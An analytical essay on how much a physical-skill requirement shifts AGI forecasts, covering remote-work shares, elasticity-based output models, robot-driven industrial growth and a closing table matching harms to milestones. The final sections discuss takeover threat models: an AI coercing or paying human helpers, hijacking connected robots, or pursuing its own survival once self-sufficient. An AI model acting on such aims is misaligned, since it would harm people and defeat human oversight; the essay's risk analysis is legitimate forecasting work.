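A modest physical requirement, such as building one model car, seems likely to add roughly zero to three years to the forecast. Three years is about the size of the Metaculus gap, which also reflects a longer Turing test and other changes, and the commenter's estimate of one or two years falls within the range. Requiring a robot to be able to do any plumber's or nurse's job would probably add more. The seven years implied by Tesla's rate of improvement may be a better guide for that requirement, although driving isn't much like nursing.

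The number of years the physical requirement adds also depends on when someone expects digital AGI. If robots reach human-level skill in 2035, the requirement adds seven years for someone who expects digital AGI in 2028, three for someone who expects it in 2032, and none for someone who shares the institute's median of 2050, since robots would be ready 15 years earlier. So dropping the requirement changes the forecasts of people with long timelines the least, even if they think physical skill is very difficult.

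The requirement may not add much time to the shortest timelines either. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, they may also work on robotics, and P could follow soon after R. The requirement adds the most time if digital AGI comes early but does little to speed up robotics, for example because engineers still have to build the machines and test them safely at normal speed.

### A survey that would isolate the effect

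A better estimate would require a survey designed for the purpose. It could work as follows:

1. Write one definition of AGI with a fixed bar, a fixed limit on cost and a fixed way of deciding when a system qualifies.
2. Make a digital version and a second version that adds physical tasks at the same bar. A third version could let the AI control any robot that a person can already operate remotely with human-level skill, which would separate understanding from hardware.
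3. Randomly assign each forecaster one version to answer first, then show the others. The first answers are free of any influence from the other versions, and the later ones show how each person's date changes.
4. Repeat the survey with a higher bar for another random group, to learn whether the physical requirement matters less when the digital one is harder.
5. Ask for the probability of AGI by several fixed years, including the chance that it never arrives, and ask everyone to make the same assumption about deliberate slowdowns.

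The analysis should start with the change in each forecaster's answer rather than the group medians. Suppose three forecasters give 2028, 2030 and 2050 for digital AGI, and 2029, 2040 and 2050 once the definition includes physical work. Their individual dates move by one, ten and zero years, so the median change is one year, even though the group's median date moves ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

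## Economic models of AI limited to digital work

Suppose a system meets a definition of AGI that covers only digital work in 2030, while robots still can't do most of what a plumber or a nurse does. How much that date matters depends on what the system could do to the economy, and what harm it could cause, without physical skills.

### How much work is digital

The best-known estimate of how much work people can do remotely comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), which used surveys of American workers in nearly 1,000 occupations. Dingel and Neiman ruled out any occupation that met at least one of 15 conditions, such as most workers being outdoors every day or the job depending heavily on moving objects. That left 37% of US jobs, which account for 46% of all wages. They call this an upper bound because their conditions exclude only jobs that clearly can't be done from home.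 The 37% includes nearly all teachers, and leaving them out would lower it by about six percentage points. The share is smaller in poorer countries, at under 25% in Mexico and Turkey.

Epoch AI looked at tasks instead of whole jobs. It had GPT-4o label whether each task in the same government database could be done remotely, and a researcher checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of tasks could be done remotely, but the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. So digital AI could take over part of many jobs but relatively few entire jobs.

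Neither figure is the share of output that AI could produce by itself. Dingel and Neiman warned in an article for CEPR, a network of economists, that jobs people can do at home probably complement jobs they can't. For example, an architect's drawings are worth little if nobody can build what they show.

### What happens when remote work becomes abundant

Economists measure this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when one input can more easily replace another. If σ is below 1, a sector that automates shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming did. If σ is above 1, its share grows, as the share of textiles did in Britain's Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI used a standard formula:

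Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, R is remote labour, N is non-remote labour, α is the remote share (0.34) and A is productivity. In a worked example, Y, R, N and A all equal 1 today, and AI multiplies remote labour by 100. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the displaced remote workers move to non-remote work. If 34 of every 100 workers do remote work now, 17 of them move, which raises the number of non-remote workers from 66 to 83 and N from 1 to 1.26.

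- With σ = 0.5, output is 1 / (0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26), or about 1.9 times today's.
- With σ = 10, output is (0.34 × 100^0.9 + 0.66 × 1.26^0.9)^(1/0.9), or about 31 times today's.

In the first case, the remote term is already close to zero, so adding more digital workers would barely raise output. Only more, or more productive, physical labour could raise it much further. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ.

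| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times the remote labour | Output with 1,000 times the remote labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 4 | 26 | 241 |
| 10 | 31 | 303 |

Epoch AI reports a doubling in the pessimistic case and more than tenfold growth in the optimistic case, which its researcher considers more likely. The result depends enormously on whether σ is above or below 1, but fairly little on whether it is 4 or 10.

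The main evidence for a high σ comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. But a lawyer working from home was doing the same legal work as before, not replacing a nurse or a farmer. Nurses and farmers mostly kept working in person. The episode may therefore show only that many office tasks could always have been done remotely. Epoch AI acknowledges this but replies that if more work can be done remotely, automating it would also have a large effect. The effect would still be limited if σ were low. With half of all work remote and a σ of 0.5, output could at most triple.

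Epoch AI also cites research on how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other, which suggests a value of about 4. This is only a rough guide to digital work, because skilled workers include surgeons, whose work is partly physical. The pessimistic value of 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods, and the value may be even lower for some kinds of production.

A constant σ is also a strong assumption when remote labour grows a thousandfold. Companies might easily replace many site visits with video calls, but once they had replaced all the visits they could, more calls wouldn't help. In a model with two kinds of firm, one of which relies heavily on physical work, σ can start above 10 and output can still stall at about 2.3 times its original level. For an AI that can't do physical work, the low end of Epoch AI's range therefore seems more plausible than its researcher suggests.

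### Effects by 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, models a more gradual change. It considers only cognitive work, assumes no rapid advance in robotics and uses an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. In its three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. The researchers did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

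In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. Physical workers gain because their work has become the scarce input.

AI also speeds up research in this model, but the new ideas raise labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, partly because research still needs people to do physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues say they probably underestimate this gain because they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

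Growth can be much faster if machines take over the scarce work too. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, AGI can do all economically valuable work using computing power, so the economy eventually automates every bottleneck and grows with its computing power. A digital AGI would have that effect only if it could also get physical work done.

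### From directed workers to robots that build robots

Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, think it could. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe an "industrial explosion" in three phases:

1. AI directs human workers. Someone with little training could wire a building by following instructions through an earpiece. Forethought's estimate is that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
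2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories that make them.
3. Machines build things with atomic precision and copy themselves much faster.

The tenfold estimate and the 1.9-fold limit on output differ because Epoch AI's formula holds the productivity of physical workers constant, whereas Forethought expects AI to raise it. Forethought's expectation is reasonable for jobs in which workers lack knowledge, but much less so for jobs like picking fruit, in which they mostly lack time.

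In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates the speed of the robot phase using government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. An economy with human workers gains little from building extra factories because there would be nobody to staff them. If factories can also make their workers, the economy can put most of its output into further growth. Binder calculates that such an economy could double its physical output roughly every year using 2017 production methods, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Reinvesting only half its output would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months.

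Growth would be slower at first because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years for overall production and about four years for electricity generation.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for output eventually doubling every week. Ten weeks of that would multiply output by about 1,000, so natural resources would soon limit the growth. This phase depends on technology that nobody has built, and its speed is much more speculative than Binder's.

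### Experiments, construction and regulation

Binder estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, not how soon one will exist. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee disagree mainly about how soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they discuss when AI could maintain and expand itself without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

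Timothy Lee's best argument is that repairs could stop robots from paying for themselves. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock. But a week of that labour is worth only about $5,000, so a robot that needed a $6,000 repair every week would never pay for itself. Lee also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to at least 100 million affordable, reliable robots. He cites a company whose simple delivery robots seemed to work well six years earlier but still aren't everywhere.

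Unwritten knowledge could cause further delays. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact, because so much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such tasks because they are profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by experimenting. But experiments in a chip factory take time, and mistakes there are expensive.

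Regulation may slow construction, but Binder doubts that regulation could stop it, since a state or country that allowed robots would become much richer than its neighbours. Cotra argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. Her estimate seems more plausible for chip design than for mines and power plants, which need permits and affect the people who live nearby.

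Growth could still be rapid if only people could do a few of the tasks. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before more workers were needed, because everyone could move to the remaining task. By the same arithmetic, if people still had to do 66% of tasks, output could grow only about 1.5-fold, so the larger increase depends on automating physical tasks too.

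### Remote control as digital work

A digital AGI might already be able to do those tasks. A person who operates a robot remotely works entirely through a computer, so the job strictly counts as digital work. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) defines AGI to include the ability to use "arbitrary teleoperated robots after very little practice". Binder argues that an AI capable of every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require spatial reasoning and physical prediction.

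The term "digital AGI" may or may not include controlling robots remotely. If it does, an AI that qualifies already has the necessary physical skill, and the remaining delay comes from building enough good robots. If the term covers only office work, the AI may still lack that skill. Today's models operate even simple robots much worse than people do, so meeting the office-work definition wouldn't show that a model could meet the stricter one.

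An AI that could break into a connected robot, drone or excavator and control it remotely could also cause physical damage without building anything. It would still be far from running an economy, since most factory robots only repeat a programmed movement.

### Which date matters for which harm

An AI can commit fraud or break into a hospital's network without any physical skill, perhaps long before it meets a definition of AGI limited to digital work. Binder notes that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities. People worried about hacking should track those abilities directly instead of waiting for AGI.

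Other harms require control of physical production. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output, so a country that automated its factories first could build far more weapons than its rivals. Binder also fears that governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens if they no longer needed them as taxpayers or soldiers. Digital AGI alone would cause only part of this, because governments would still need soldiers and factory workers.

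Cotra suggests three milestones for AI development in Planned Obsolescence. AI reaches "adequacy" when it could make at least some progress without people, "parity" when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. She applies these separately to AI research, which is mostly digital, and to AI production, which includes making chips and running power plants. The table matches the main concerns to milestones of this kind.

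| Concern | Milestone to date it by | Physical skill needed from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, hacking and manipulation | Skill at the particular task | None |
| Unemployment among office workers | AI that does their work reliably and cheaply enough for employers | None |
| Much faster AI progress | Parity in AI research | None directly, though more chips may be needed |
| Unemployment among physical workers | Robots that do their work at a competitive cost | Yes |
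| Military or industrial dominance | Automated production of machines and weapons | Yes |
| AI takeover with human help | AI that can persuade, pay or coerce enough people | Little, because people supply it |
| Extinction caused by an AI that intends to survive | AI that can maintain and reproduce itself without people | Yes |

Cotra calls the last of these milestones "self-sufficient AI". An AI that killed everyone before reaching it would eventually shut down when the power plants failed. That dependence on human-run power plants would deter only an AI that cares about its own survival, not a person who uses AI to help design a pathogen or an AI whose goal doesn't require it to keep running.

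Cotra points out that an AI could take over before it becomes self-sufficient, because it could hold power while still relying on people for physical work. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people and wants researchers to track how that number changes. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI might need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers. Timothy Lee doubts it will fall that low, because mines, cables and machines all over the world need somebody nearby to deal with the last 1% of problems.

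These milestones mark when a harm becomes possible, which may be long before it happens, if it ever does. In forecasts for 2026, summarised with another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra gave near-full automation of AI research a 10% chance, self-sufficient AI 2.5% and an unrecoverable loss of control 0.5%.
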